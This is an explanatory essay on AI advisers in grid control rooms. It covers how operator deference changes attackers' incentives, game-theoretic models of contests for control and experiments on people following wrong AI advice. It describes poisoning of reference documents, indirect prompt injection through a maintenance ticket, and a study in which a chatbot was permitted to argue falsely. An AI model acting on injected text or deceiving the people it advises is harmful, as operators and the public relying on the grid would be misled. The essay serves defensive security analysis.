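# How operator deference to AI changes where adversaries choose to attack

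## Operators, AI advisers and the claim to be tested

People who run power grids, hospital wards, computer networks and software projects increasingly take advice from AI systems. The AI system, or *adviser*, reads data and recommends an action, such as rerouting power or accepting a change to a program. A person, the *operator*, decides whether to take that action. Older, non-AI equipment or software, the *legacy controller*, usually carries out the decision and may block actions that exceed fixed limits.

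Attackers could always target the operator or the controller. An AI adviser gives them a third target, but it has no power of its own, so it is useful to an attacker only to the extent that the operator follows its advice. This leads to the claim, which is hard to check, that attackers will shift toward the AI as operators defer more to it, and that operators can protect themselves by trusting it less.

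### A fictional control room

For example, one operator might be on shift in the control room of a regional electricity grid on a hot afternoon, when a line into the city is close to its limit. An AI adviser reads line loads, equipment temperatures, the weather forecast, the utility's procedures and its maintenance tickets, and recommends moving some of the flow to a second line. The operator agrees and enters the command. At the substation, a twenty-year-old control device opens one breaker and closes another. The device also has a fixed rule that blocks any command that would energize a line crews have grounded for repair.

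The room is fictional, though grid companies are thinking along these lines. ERCOT, which manages 90 percent of the Texas electric load, describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) decision-support systems that could give its operators recommendations in real time. Its existing uses were more modest, a forecasting tool and a tool that flags odd market prices. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) put a machine-learning assistant into a simulation of contingency analysis, the control-room job of working out what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, wrote that PJM, another American grid operator, wants better AI tools but is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Deference matters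 in this arrangement because the AI supplies more and more of the reasoning while the human keeps all of the authority.

The fictional adviser uses a large language model nearer the equipment than is common today. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US infrastructure security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places large language models mostly on the business side of a utility and predictive models, which forecast a load or flag an anomaly, nearer the equipment. In the example, predictive models supply the forecasts, and a language model reads the documents and writes the recommendation. The language model matters here because some attacks only work on a system that reads text.

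An adversary could intervene at any stage between the data and the breaker:

| Stage | In the control room | Where an adversary could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Readings, forecasts, procedures and tickets reach the adviser | Falsify the readings or alter the documents |
| Recommendation | The adviser proposes moving flow to the second line | Tamper with the model, its stored memory or a vendor's update |
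| Human decision | The operator accepts, checks or rejects the proposal | Deceive or bribe the operator, or steal the operator's login |
| Physical action | The legacy controller moves the breakers, within its limits | Send commands straight to the controller |

An attacker who can send commands straight to the controller does not need the operator, but one who has corrupted the adviser needs the operator to follow its advice and the controller to accept the command, so the rule about grounded lines can still block the attack. False readings may reach the operator's screen as well as the adviser, in which case a glance at the screen appears to confirm the bad advice.

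Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from Australia's national science agency, describe a similar grid scenario in which an adversary compromises a source that a vendor's assistant reads, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, may accept it "because it appears procedurally consistent". Stress then spreads to neighboring systems, and other tools reuse the same bad information, which slows the recovery. The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows that such an attack is coherent but not how often adversaries would attempt it.

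### Deference and automation bias

*Deference* is the share of the adviser's recommendations that the operator follows without an independent check. If the adviser makes twenty recommendations in a shift and the operator carries out fifteen without consulting anything else, deference is 75 percent. An operator who checks a recommendation, finds it sound and follows it is not deferring. An independent check must use a source other than those the adviser used. CISA suggests training staff to use alternative sensors, or their own senses.

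Deference here refers to what operators do, regardless of how they feel about the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which can be observed. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An operator who complains about the adviser but always follows it without checking has a deference of 100 percent.

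Following an adviser that is nearly always right saves time and probably prevents some errors, so high deference is not a mistake in itself. The harm comes from following wrong advice, which needs a separate measure, the *wrong-advice follow rate*, defined as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. If the adviser is wrong four times in a month and the operator acts on three of those recommendations, the rate is 75 percent. Deference and the wrong-advice follow rate need not rise and fall together. An operator who accepts routine advice unchecked but checks anything drastic could score high on deference and still catch most of the errors that matter. Checking every recommendation could bring the deference score to zero, but if the readings used for those checks were falsified, the operator could still miss every error.

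*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that researchers still borrow, for instance in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software. It leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments run in collaboration with Mosier, defines as follows:

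- An *omission error* happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. The adviser does not mention an overheating transformer, and the operator overlooks the gauge that shows it.
- A *commission error* happens when people follow an automated directive without verifying it, or even though other information contradicts it. The adviser recommends switching in a line that the operator's own board lists as out of service, and the operator tries to switch it in.

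Students in Skitka's flight simulation made both kinds of error, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not. Omission errors fall outside the definition of deference, since there is no recommendation to follow. They still belong in the account, because an adversary might gain as much when an adviser stays silent as when it gives bad advice.

### Compromise, poisoning and prompt injection

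*Compromise* means gaining influence over what a target says or does. An adversary who can choose the adviser's next recommendation has compromised the adviser, and one who has bribed the operator has compromised the operator. Partial influence counts, so an adversary who can corrupt only the advice about one substation has still compromised the adviser.

*Poisoning* means corrupting an adviser through its training data, stored memory or reference documents. For example, an attacker alters a step in a switching procedure in the library the adviser consults, and the adviser passes the altered step to the operator.

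*Prompt injection* means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats the text as an instruction. For example, a maintenance ticket contains a sentence meant for the adviser, and the adviser acts on it as if the operator had typed it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, traces the problem to how language models work. Developers try to mark some text as instruction and the rest as data, but the underlying model "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a system with legitimate access that an outsider can steer into using it for the outsider's benefit.

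Both terms are standard. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers poisoning, attacks through suppliers, and direct and indirect prompt injection. The maintenance ticket is an indirect case because the text arrives in something the adviser reads, not from the person at the keyboard. Poisoning corrupts what the adviser has learned or looks up, while injection gives it a command, though a single doctored document could do either.

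### Advisers, agents and the approval click

An AI adviser recommends actions, while an *agent*, as CISA describes it, is software that can process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. CISA treats the two differently. A utility can feed a passive system's recommendations into its existing process for approving changes. With an active system that directly influences control, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". The agencies also hold that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial settings.

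The line between an AI that advises and one that acts blurs when an agent has to ask permission. Suppose the control room replaces its adviser with an agent that draws up a forty-step switching plan and waits for one click. An operator who clicks without reading the plan has formally made the decision but has deferred completely, following forty recommendations without checking any of them. A developer who accepts an agent's code unread is in the same position. Requiring approval protects the system only to the extent that people read what they are approving.

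If the agent never asks, the operator has no decision left to make, and compromising the agent becomes much more like compromising the controller.

### Three parts of the claim

The claim runs together three statements:

1. Deference raises the value of compromising the adviser.
2. Attackers respond to that value.
3. Distrust lowers it.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A corrupted adviser might be very useful to attackers in a control room where everyone defers to it, yet attackers might keep stealing passwords because they are good at it and it works. Or attackers might put great effort into corrupting advisers because they have heard that operators follow AI advice blindly, even in places where operators don't.

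If deference makes an AI adviser a more valuable target, wrong advice should lead to more wrong actions where operators check less. It would count against this claim if operators who seldom check carried out no more wrong recommendations than operators who check often, or if a controller's limits stopped every harmful command regardless of who proposed it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) also give reason to doubt the claim in *Position*, a paper on attacks against humans and AI working together. They argue that fooling the model is only half of a successful attack, because a person still has to act on the output. They also expect attacks to limit themselves, because visible errors make users trust the AI less, and an AI that nobody consults has no influence. They infer this from studies of how people react to an AI's mistakes, so it applies best to mistakes that people notice, and a wrong recommendation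 that looks right would not set off the same reaction.

The statement about attackers predicts *target substitution*, an attacker's move from one target to another when the second becomes relatively easier or more rewarding to attack. If attackers turned to the adviser because the control room had replaced its old controller with a well-defended one, that would be target substitution, but it would not support the prediction, which requires deference to cause the move. Evidence against the prediction would be attackers who kept targeting logins and old controllers where deference had risen, or who attacked advisers just as often where nobody followed the advice. A lack of real incidents would be weaker evidence, because utilities may not recognise these attacks. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could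 not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, a utility could act on corrupted advice and record the result as operator error.

An operator might aim for both *calibrated trust*, which is relying on the adviser to a degree that matches how often it is right, and *calibrated distrust*, which is checking it to a degree that matches the chance that someone has compromised it and the harm that would follow. An adviser that has been right 99 times in 100 deserves a good deal of trust, but that record reflects ordinary mistakes, and an adversary who compromises the adviser can choose its next mistake. So an operator might follow that adviser on routine load changes and still check every recommendation that could cut power to a hospital.

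Distrust would fail as a defense if suspicious operators followed wrong advice about as often as trusting ones, perhaps because they could not tell which advice was wrong. It could also reduce what attackers gain but still not be worthwhile, if operators rejected so much good advice that the grid ran worse than before. Attackers might even want operators to distrust the AI. Fan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lu and colleagues on attacks designed to reduce people's trust in an AI and their reliance on it.

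### How little of the attack literature includes the operator

Research on attacking AI systems has mostly left out the operator. To measure this gap, Fan and colleagues started with security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to make a model get them wrong. The list held 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025. A keyword filter kept the 5,719 whose title or abstract used a word such as "human", "trust" or "decision-making". Software then scored how closely each abstract matched descriptions of six human-related topics, and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

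Only nine papers, about 0.1 percent of the list, dealt meaningfully with human factors. Four were about trust in AI systems, three about ethical and social implications, and two about whether people can perceive the alterations. None covered systems with a human in the loop or how attacks affect decision-making, the two topics most relevant to the control room.

The count is probably too low. A relevant paper whose abstract used unexpected wording would have dropped out before anyone read it, and the list leaves out work that appeared only in medical or human-factors journals. Fan and colleagues' own bibliography includes a 2021 study in *Nature Communications* that tested both human readers and a diagnostic AI on adversarial medical images, yet their tally for 2021 is zero. Even ten times as many papers would make up less than one percent of the list. Fan and colleagues also report that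 most of the few studies that include people show the altered input to the human and the model separately, so they cannot show whether the person would have accepted the model's mistake.

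## Comparing what each target is worth to an attacker

A defender can begin testing the claim that deference raises the value of compromising the adviser with a short piece of arithmetic. The gain an attacker can expect from a target is roughly:

chance of compromise × chance that someone acts on the result × harm − cost

This treats the harm as the attacker's gain, which fits a saboteur better than a thief. Harm and cost must be in the same unit, but any unit works because only the comparison between targets matters.

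### The operator against the adviser

Suppose a harmful switching action in the fictional control room would be worth 100 to an attacker, where this and all the other numbers here are invented. The attacker has a 0.3 chance of compromising the operator, at a cost of 5. A bribed operator, or an intruder with the operator's login, can act without anyone else's agreement, so the chance that a successful compromise leads to the switching action is 1. The expected gain is 0.3 × 1 × 100 − 5, or 25.

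The attacker has a better chance of compromising the adviser (0.5), but the attempt costs 15. Bad advice does no harm unless the operator follows it. If the operator defers on a share *d* of recommendations and catches every bad one among the rest, the expected gain is 0.5 × *d* × 100 − 15, or 50*d* − 15. At 30 percent deference, the attack breaks even. At 80 percent, it is worth 25, the same as attacking the operator, and above 80 percent the adviser is the better target.

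Real operators will miss some of the bad advice they check. Suppose an operator defers on 60 percent of recommendations, checks the other 40 percent, and misses half of the bad ones there. The operator then follows 80 percent of bad advice, so the adviser is worth as much to an attacker as the other target at a deference of only 60 percent. The formula should use the rate at which operators follow bad advice. Deference is a stand-in for that rate, which takes experiments to measure.

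The 80 percent threshold is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If the chance of compromising the adviser were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the adviser would match the operator's value only at 100 percent deference, and if it were 0.6, at 67 percent. A legacy controller that blocked half of all harmful commands, whoever sent them, would also raise the threshold to 100 percent, because the adviser's higher cost matters more when there is less to gain. Few defenders could estimate these chances to within ten percentage points, so the exact threshold doesn't deserve much weight. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because in this formula more deference always makes the adviser more valuable and doesn't change the operator's value.

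Deference does not affect the value of the legacy controller either, because an attacker who commands it directly does not need the operator. If attacking the controller had an expected gain above 35, it would be worth more than attacking the adviser even if the operator followed every recommendation.

### One adviser serving ten sites

A vendor can sell the same adviser to many utilities. If the adviser serves ten control rooms and a single compromise reaches all of them, the possible harm becomes 1,000 while the cost stays at 15. The expected gain is then 500*d* − 15, which reaches 25 when deference is 8 percent.

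| Deference | Gain from one operator | Gain from the adviser, one site | Gain from the adviser, ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25 | −11 | 25 |
| 30% | 25 | 0 | 135 |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 235 |
| 80% | 25 | 25 | 385 |
| 100% | 25 | 35 | 485 |

This change is much bigger than any plausible shift in one operator's habits could produce. It also means that an operator who defers very little may still be using an attractive target because of how people at the other nine sites behave.

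The 8 percent figure generously assumes that the bad advice is equally damaging at every site and that the operators follow it before they hear about the first incident. If it worked at only three of the ten sites, the threshold would be about 27 percent. The comparison also sets ten sites against one operator. An attacker able to target all ten operators could expect 250 from them, and the adviser would be worth more only above 53 percent deference. That threshold is still well below 80 percent because the attacker pays for the adviser once and for the operators ten times.

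Attackers have gone through a shared supplier before. RSA sells authentication tokens, which other organizations use to control who can log in. According to *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a paper partly written at RSA's laboratories, the attackers who breached RSA reportedly aimed ultimately to steal military secrets or intellectual property from the organizations that relied on those tokens. *FlipThem*, a later paper that builds on *FlipIt*, dates the breach to 2011. The case fits the arithmetic, but one breach is little evidence of how often attackers reason this way.

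### A contest for control of the adviser

The simple formula treats the chance of compromise as fixed. But whoever runs the adviser will probably defend it harder as more people depend on it, which could cancel some or all of the attacker's advantage. The CloudControl model in *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) includes this response.

The model's three players are an attacker, a defender and a device, such as a self-driving car. A cloud service sends commands to the device, which can obey them or fall back on its own simpler controls. The attacker tries to take over the service in secret, and the defender, who administers the service, tries to keep control of it. The paper predates today's AI advisers, but the parts carry over fairly naturally. The adviser takes the place of the cloud service, the vendor or security team is the defender, and the operator takes the place of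 the device.

The attacker and the defender play a game called FlipIt, which van Dijk and colleagues devised to study takeovers that the victim doesn't notice. Each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button always gives the player control of a resource, but each press counts against the player. The light flashes if the other side had control until then, and the player has no other way to find out. A press represents a successful break-in by the attacker or a step by the defender such as changing the passwords or reinstalling the software. Each side tries to control the resource for as much of the time as possible with as few presses as possible.

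CloudControl uses the version in which both sides move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender resets the adviser once a month and the attacker breaks in once every five months. Each break-in is equally likely to fall at any point in the month, so the attacker holds the adviser for half a month on average before the next reset. The attacker therefore has control for half a month out of every five, or 10 percent of the time. In general, as long as the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker's share of control is the attacker's rate divided by twice the defender's.

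### The decision to trust

Control has a fixed value in the original FlipIt, but in CloudControl its value depends on whether anyone obeys. Pawlick and colleagues calculate that value with a second game, a *signaling game*, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and the receiver must act after seeing only the sender's message. Here the hidden fact is who controls the cloud.

The message can be high-risk or low-risk. In the paper's vehicle example, the car compares the steering command from the cloud with the one its own controls would have chosen. The command is high-risk if the two differ greatly and low-risk otherwise. In a control room, a high-risk message would be a recommendation far from anything the operator would have done unaided. It might be an attack, or the adviser might have detected something the operator missed.

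The receiver's choice turns on the *trust benefit*, which is how much better off the receiver can expect to be by trusting a message of a given risk level than by ignoring it. If *p* is the chance that the attacker is in control, then:

trust benefit = *p* × (benefit of trusting the attacker's message) + (1 − *p*) × (benefit of trusting the defender's message)

Trusting an attacker's message usually harms the operator. Suppose an operator who follows a high-risk recommendation gains 2 if the adviser is sound and loses 98 if an attacker controls the adviser. If *p* is the probability of compromise, the expected benefit of following the recommendation is 2 × (1 − *p*) − 98 × *p*, which is zero when *p* is 2 percent. An operator who thinks the chance of compromise is above 2 percent should therefore ignore high-risk recommendations, even though the great majority are honest.

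This calculation uses only the overall chance of compromise because the message provides no evidence about who sent it. An attacker who sent a kind of message the defender never sends would be easy to spot, so in the cases that matter the attacker sends the same kind as the defender, which game theorists call *pooling*.

### How each game feeds the other

FlipIt determines how much of the time the attacker controls the adviser. That share is also the chance that any given message comes from the attacker, so it goes into the trust benefit and determines which messages the receiver trusts. This trust determines how much control is worth to each side, and therefore how often each side moves in FlipIt.

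Neither game can come first, because nobody sees the takeovers happen. Pawlick and colleagues therefore look for a point where the two games agree, which they call a *Gestalt equilibrium*. At this point, the attacker's share of control leads to a pattern of trust, that pattern sets the value of control, and that value leads back to the same share.

The simple expected-gain formula includes the effect of operator deference on the value of an attack, but it omits how frequent compromise can reduce that deference.

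### How often each side moves

The paper gives the rates at which each side moves once neither could do better by changing its own rate alone. They depend on what a move costs each player and what control is worth to each. One case is the most relevant to a well-run adviser. It is the one where the defender has the cost advantage, meaning that a move costs the defender less, relative to what control is worth to the defender, than it costs the attacker relative to the attacker's value. The rates are then:

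- Defender's rate = attacker's value ÷ (2 × attacker's cost)
- Attacker's rate = (defender's cost × attacker's value²) ÷ (2 × attacker's cost² × defender's value)

Dividing the attacker's rate by twice the defender's gives the attacker's share of control:

- Attacker's share = (defender's cost × attacker's value) ÷ (2 × attacker's cost × defender's value)

The defender's reset rate depends on the attacker's value and cost, not the defender's own, because it is the rate at which an attack just breaks even. If the defender reset the adviser less often, each break-in would earn more than it cost and the attacker would attack more.

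Suppose a reset costs the defender 1, a break-in costs the attacker 5, and a month of control is worth 10 to each of them. The defender resets 10 ÷ (2 × 5) = 1 time a month. The attacker breaks in (1 × 10²) ÷ (2 × 5² × 10) = 0.2 times a month, or once every five months. The attacker is in control (1 × 10) ÷ (2 × 5 × 10) = 10 percent of the time, as in the earlier example.

If deference doubles, the attacker gets twice as much out of each month of control, because operators follow twice as much bad advice. The defender may also have twice as much at stake, because operators follow twice as much good advice. The table shows what happens when both values double and when only one does.

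| | Attacker's value | Defender's value | Resets per month | Break-ins per month | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Both values double | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Only the attacker's doubles | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the defender's doubles | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 5% |

When deference doubles the stakes for both sides, both move twice as often, but the attacker's share doesn't change because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two values. This qualifies the idea that deference invites attack. There are more attacks, and the defender spends twice as much on resets, but the adviser is no more likely to be compromised at any given moment. Each day of compromise does more damage, though, because operators follow more of the bad advice.

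The result depends on the defender's stake keeping pace with the attacker's, and it might not. A vendor that charges a flat subscription could lose little when a customer's grid fails. The gap could be especially wide for an adviser that serves many sites. If moving from one site to ten makes control worth ten times as much to the attacker but only twice as much to the vendor, and costs stay the same, the attacker's share rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. A utility judging its adviser's exposure would therefore want to know what the vendor stands to lose, as well as how many customers the vendor has.

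van Dijk and colleagues add a more encouraging result. A defender who moves fast enough can make every attack a losing proposition, so that a rational attacker gives up entirely. In the example, any schedule of more than one reset a month would do it. That is affordable only when resets are cheap, which is why they recommend technology such as virtual machines, whose software an administrator can quickly rebuild from a clean copy. The defender also has to keep up the pace after the attacks stop, when slowing down would save money. And the pace required rises with the attacker's value. If deference doubles, the defender needs more than two resets a month, and if the attacker's value rises tenfold because the adviser serves ten sites, more than ten.

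### What happens when the receiver rejects risky advice

Pawlick and colleagues solve the combined model for one family of payoffs. In that family, the receiver benefits from trusting a high-risk message only if the chance of compromise is low enough, but always benefits from trusting a low-risk message, even one from the attacker. The second condition could easily hold, because a slightly bad route from a compromised navigation service may still be better than no route. The attacker and the defender would both prefer the receiver to trust high-risk messages.

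While the chance of compromise is low, both senders use high-risk messages and the receiver trusts them. Once that chance passes the break-even point, the receiver starts rejecting high-risk messages. A rejected message is worth less to the attacker than any trusted one, so the attacker switches to low-risk messages, which the receiver still trusts.

In the earlier example, the break-even point is 2 percent, so an operator facing a 10 percent chance of compromise rejects high-risk advice. Suppose that limiting the adviser to low-risk advice cuts the monthly value of controlling it from 10 to 3 for the attacker and from 10 to 6 for the defender. The share formula now gives (1 × 3) ÷ (2 × 5 × 6), or 5 percent. That is still above 2 percent, so the operator keeps rejecting high-risk advice and the loop has settled. The attacker's gross gain falls from 1 a month (10 percent of 10) to 0.15 a month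 (5 percent of 3). However, the attacker still controls the adviser one day in twenty, and the operator follows its low-risk advice on those days.

Rejecting risky advice therefore limits the harm but doesn't end the compromise. It also means operators ignore high-risk advice from an honest adviser. In a control room, that advice might include the most valuable recommendations, such as an unusual switching plan that would prevent a blackout.

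The loop does not always settle. If the break-even point in the example were 7 percent, the operator would reject high-risk advice when the chance of compromise was 10 percent. That chance would then fall to 5 percent, so the operator would trust high-risk advice again and the chance would go back up. Pawlick and colleagues left open the question of when their equilibrium is guaranteed to exist.

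### What later work added

The same research group applied the idea to medical devices in *Strategic Trust in Cloud-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with an Application to Glucose Control* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017). They called it *strategic trust*, meaning trust that takes into account what an attacker would gain. The fullest version is in *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018), which lets a device use several cloud services at once and calculates the payoffs from how well the physical system performs.

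They tested it on a simulated pair of autonomous vehicles that steer using position and angle readings, some of which an attacker can falsify. A reading counts as high-risk if it is far from what the vehicle expected. The researchers scored each run by a cost that rises as the vehicles stray from their intended paths or have to steer harder, and averaged it over ten trials:

| What the attacker sends | What the vehicles do | Average cost |
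|---|---|---|
| High-risk readings | Trust them | 191,463 |
| High-risk readings | Reject them | 42,531 |
| Low-risk readings, after adapting | Trust them | 93,448 |

Rejecting high-risk readings cut the cost by 78 percent against an attacker who did not adapt, but by 51 percent once the attacker switched to low-risk readings. Testing the filter only against the original attack would therefore have overestimated its benefit. Results varied enough that the costliest trial with an adapted attacker was worse than two of the ten trials in which the vehicles trusted high-risk readings.

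Pawlick and colleagues then considered what happens when low-risk messages become dangerous too. They supposed that new malware made one of the position signals easier to attack, raising the chance of compromise from 3 percent to 10 percent. The vehicles did best to ignore that signal altogether. But an attacker has no reason to take control of a signal that nobody uses, so the attacks would stop, the vehicles would start trusting the signal again, and the attacks would resume. The vehicles can escape this cycle by trusting the signal only some of the time, at random, often enough to benefit from it but not so often that frequent attacks become worthwhile.

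The average cost was 923,300 when the vehicles kept trusting the signal, 133,043 when they ignored it and 136,873 when they trusted it some of the time. The researchers describe this as an improvement by a factor of at least six, but three disastrous trials account for most of the difference. The median cost of trusting the signal was about 245,000, less than twice the median cost of ignoring it. A grid operator might reasonably care more about the disasters than about the median, but ten trials are too few to tell how often disasters would happen.

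Allowing partial trust let Pawlick and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions. They also showed that the receiver's readiness to stop listening caps the chance of compromise, however few resources an attack takes. Suppose the operator gains 1 from an honest low-risk recommendation and loses 4 from one sent by an attacker. The trust benefit is zero at a 20 percent chance of compromise. Above that, the operator would ignore the adviser, and the adviser would be worthless to the attacker, so in equilibrium the chance of compromise can't exceed 20 percent.

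This is the best theoretical case for distrust as a defense. It requires a receiver who knows roughly how likely a compromise is and who stops listening when the risk gets too high. The group's later work takes the same approach. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, set a device's starting trust in a cloud signal at one minus the attacker's share of control, so a 10 percent share would mean 90 percent trust. Ge and Zhu (2024) stress that an adversary can also influence trust itself, which "can be deliberately shaped by the entities that control it".

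### Limits of the model

CloudControl assumes that all the players are rational and know the payoffs. The defender's rate depends on what control is worth to the attacker and what a break-in costs, and a utility or vendor would have to guess at both. The trust benefit depends on the chance of compromise, which a theorist can calculate by solving the game. The operator doesn't see that chance and has only the adviser's track record and perhaps a few warnings from the security team. An attacker who learned the defender's schedule would also do better than the formula allows.

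The receiver in the paper is a machine, a car that always has its own steering command to compare with the one from the cloud and applies its rule every time. An operator may have no independent answer to compare with the adviser's, particularly after years of leaving the analysis to it. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on game theory in cybersecurity, notes that people may rely on rules of thumb and respond to how a choice is framed. An operator may therefore keep deferring as compromise becomes more likely, and the part of the loop that protects the receiver would then fail.

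Pawlick and colleagues also acknowledge that they solved only one of many possible arrangements of payoffs. Their case assumes that trusting low-risk messages is always worthwhile. In a power grid, an attacker might be able to do serious damage with advice that looks ordinary, in which case the conclusion that low-risk attacks do limited harm would not follow.

FlipIt assumes that nobody can control only part of the resource. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a recent extension of the game, lists the same assumption. An attacker who had poisoned only the procedures for one substation would not fit. In its basic form, FlipIt also assumes that a reset always works. van Dijk and colleagues note that a software patch will not remove an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw, although reinstalling the software would. Restoring an adviser from a backup that already contained the altered procedure would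 fail in a similar way.

CloudControl's most important limit for studying target substitution is that its attacker can attack only the adviser. When the defender has the cost advantage, the attacker's gains from controlling the adviser equal the cost of the break-ins, leaving a net gain of zero. A rational attacker would then switch to any profitable target, such as an operator worth 25 in the simple comparison. Other games, such as *FlipThem*, include several resources, but CloudControl describes how hard two sides will fight over an adviser once the attacker has chosen it. Evidence on whether real attackers choose advisers over stolen passwords has to come from the historical record.

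## Measuring how often people follow wrong advice from an AI

The expected-gain formula includes how often operators follow wrong advice. In experiments so far, people have followed anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of it. An average across so wide a range would mean very little. It is more useful to know which conditions raise or lower the figure, and which of them hold in a control room.

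### What to count

An experimenter needs three numbers: how often people follow right advice, how often they follow wrong advice, and what they would have decided with no adviser at all. The simplest measure, how often people agree with the AI, lumps right and wrong advice together. Suppose two operators each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, and each operator follows 90:

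| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Operator B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% |

Operators A and B have the same agreement score, but if an attacker controlled the adviser, B would follow all of its wrong advice and A would follow none. Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 reported this kind of agreement score, and 8 reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice, which has the same flaw.

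The wrong-advice follow rate also needs a baseline, which is how often operators would make the same mistakes without advice. Suppose operators act on 7 of 10 wrong recommendations but would have made 3 of those 7 mistakes working alone. The follow rate is 70 percent, but the advice caused only 4 of the errors, so an attacker who corrupts the adviser gains only those 4.

Surveys of how much people trust the adviser are a poor substitute for either number. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with honest ones. A utility that relied on a trust survey might therefore see no change after a compromise.

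Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (20 of 22) ask people to decide alone first and then show them the advice. This supplies the baseline and allows two more precise measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

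If relative self-reliance is 65 percent, people who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 35 percent of the time when the AI gave them wrong advice. This rate is close to what an attacker would want to know. But an operator in a control room often sees the recommendation before forming a view, and may find it harder to resist than someone who has already chosen an answer.

Advice from a language model is also harder to score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual measures assume one clear recommendation and one decision, while people go back and forth with a language model and keep some parts of its answer. An operator might correct two steps of a forty-step switching plan and carry out the rest. By a count of steps, this operator followed 95 percent of the plan, but if one step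 was harmful, all that matters is whether the operator corrected it.

Deference is even harder to measure, because researchers have to record whether people consulted another source before following the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking this directly, for instance by logging whether people open the sources an AI cites. Some experiments avoid the problem by removing other sources, so people can check the advice only against their own knowledge.

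### Advisers that were always right, sometimes right or never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. They ran four experiments with the same basic procedure. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles daily would reach half its ten-day size. (The answer is day nine.)

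Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched answers.

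| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Last question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the participant was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the participant was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the participant had right and was sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | One the participant had right and was sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |

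The third experiment shows most clearly how often people follow wrong advice, because the adviser's last answer was always wrong. In the first two experiments, that answer was right for about half of the participants. But Jones and colleagues analyzed the wrong advice separately in the first experiment, and found that 96 percent of people accepted it from an adviser that had always been right before, compared with 71 percent from one that had been right half the time.

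People who learned the right answer after each conversation were three times as likely to follow the adviser with the good record as the one with the bad record. Without that feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice. They followed the consistently wrong adviser slightly more often than the helpful one (48 percent against 38 percent), but with only 97 people in the two groups, that gap could easily be due to chance.

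Some people would have changed their answers without any persuasion, especially when they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated how many from the participants' confidence, assuming that a person with no idea would switch half the time and a person who was certain would never switch. The estimate was about 40 percent in the first experiment and 3 percent in the third. With the never-right adviser, the rates were 61 percent and 21 percent, so the adviser added about 20 percentage points in both experiments, though the increase in the third could have been due to chance.

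The 67 percent figure from the third experiment is probably the most worrying for an operator. It is the share of people who, after seeing an adviser's good record confirmed four times, gave up a correct answer they had been, on average, 95 percent sure of. A utility would be unlikely to keep an adviser that was always wrong, so a compromised adviser would more likely be one with a good record.

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. There was little sign that people started out wary and relaxed as the adviser proved reliable.

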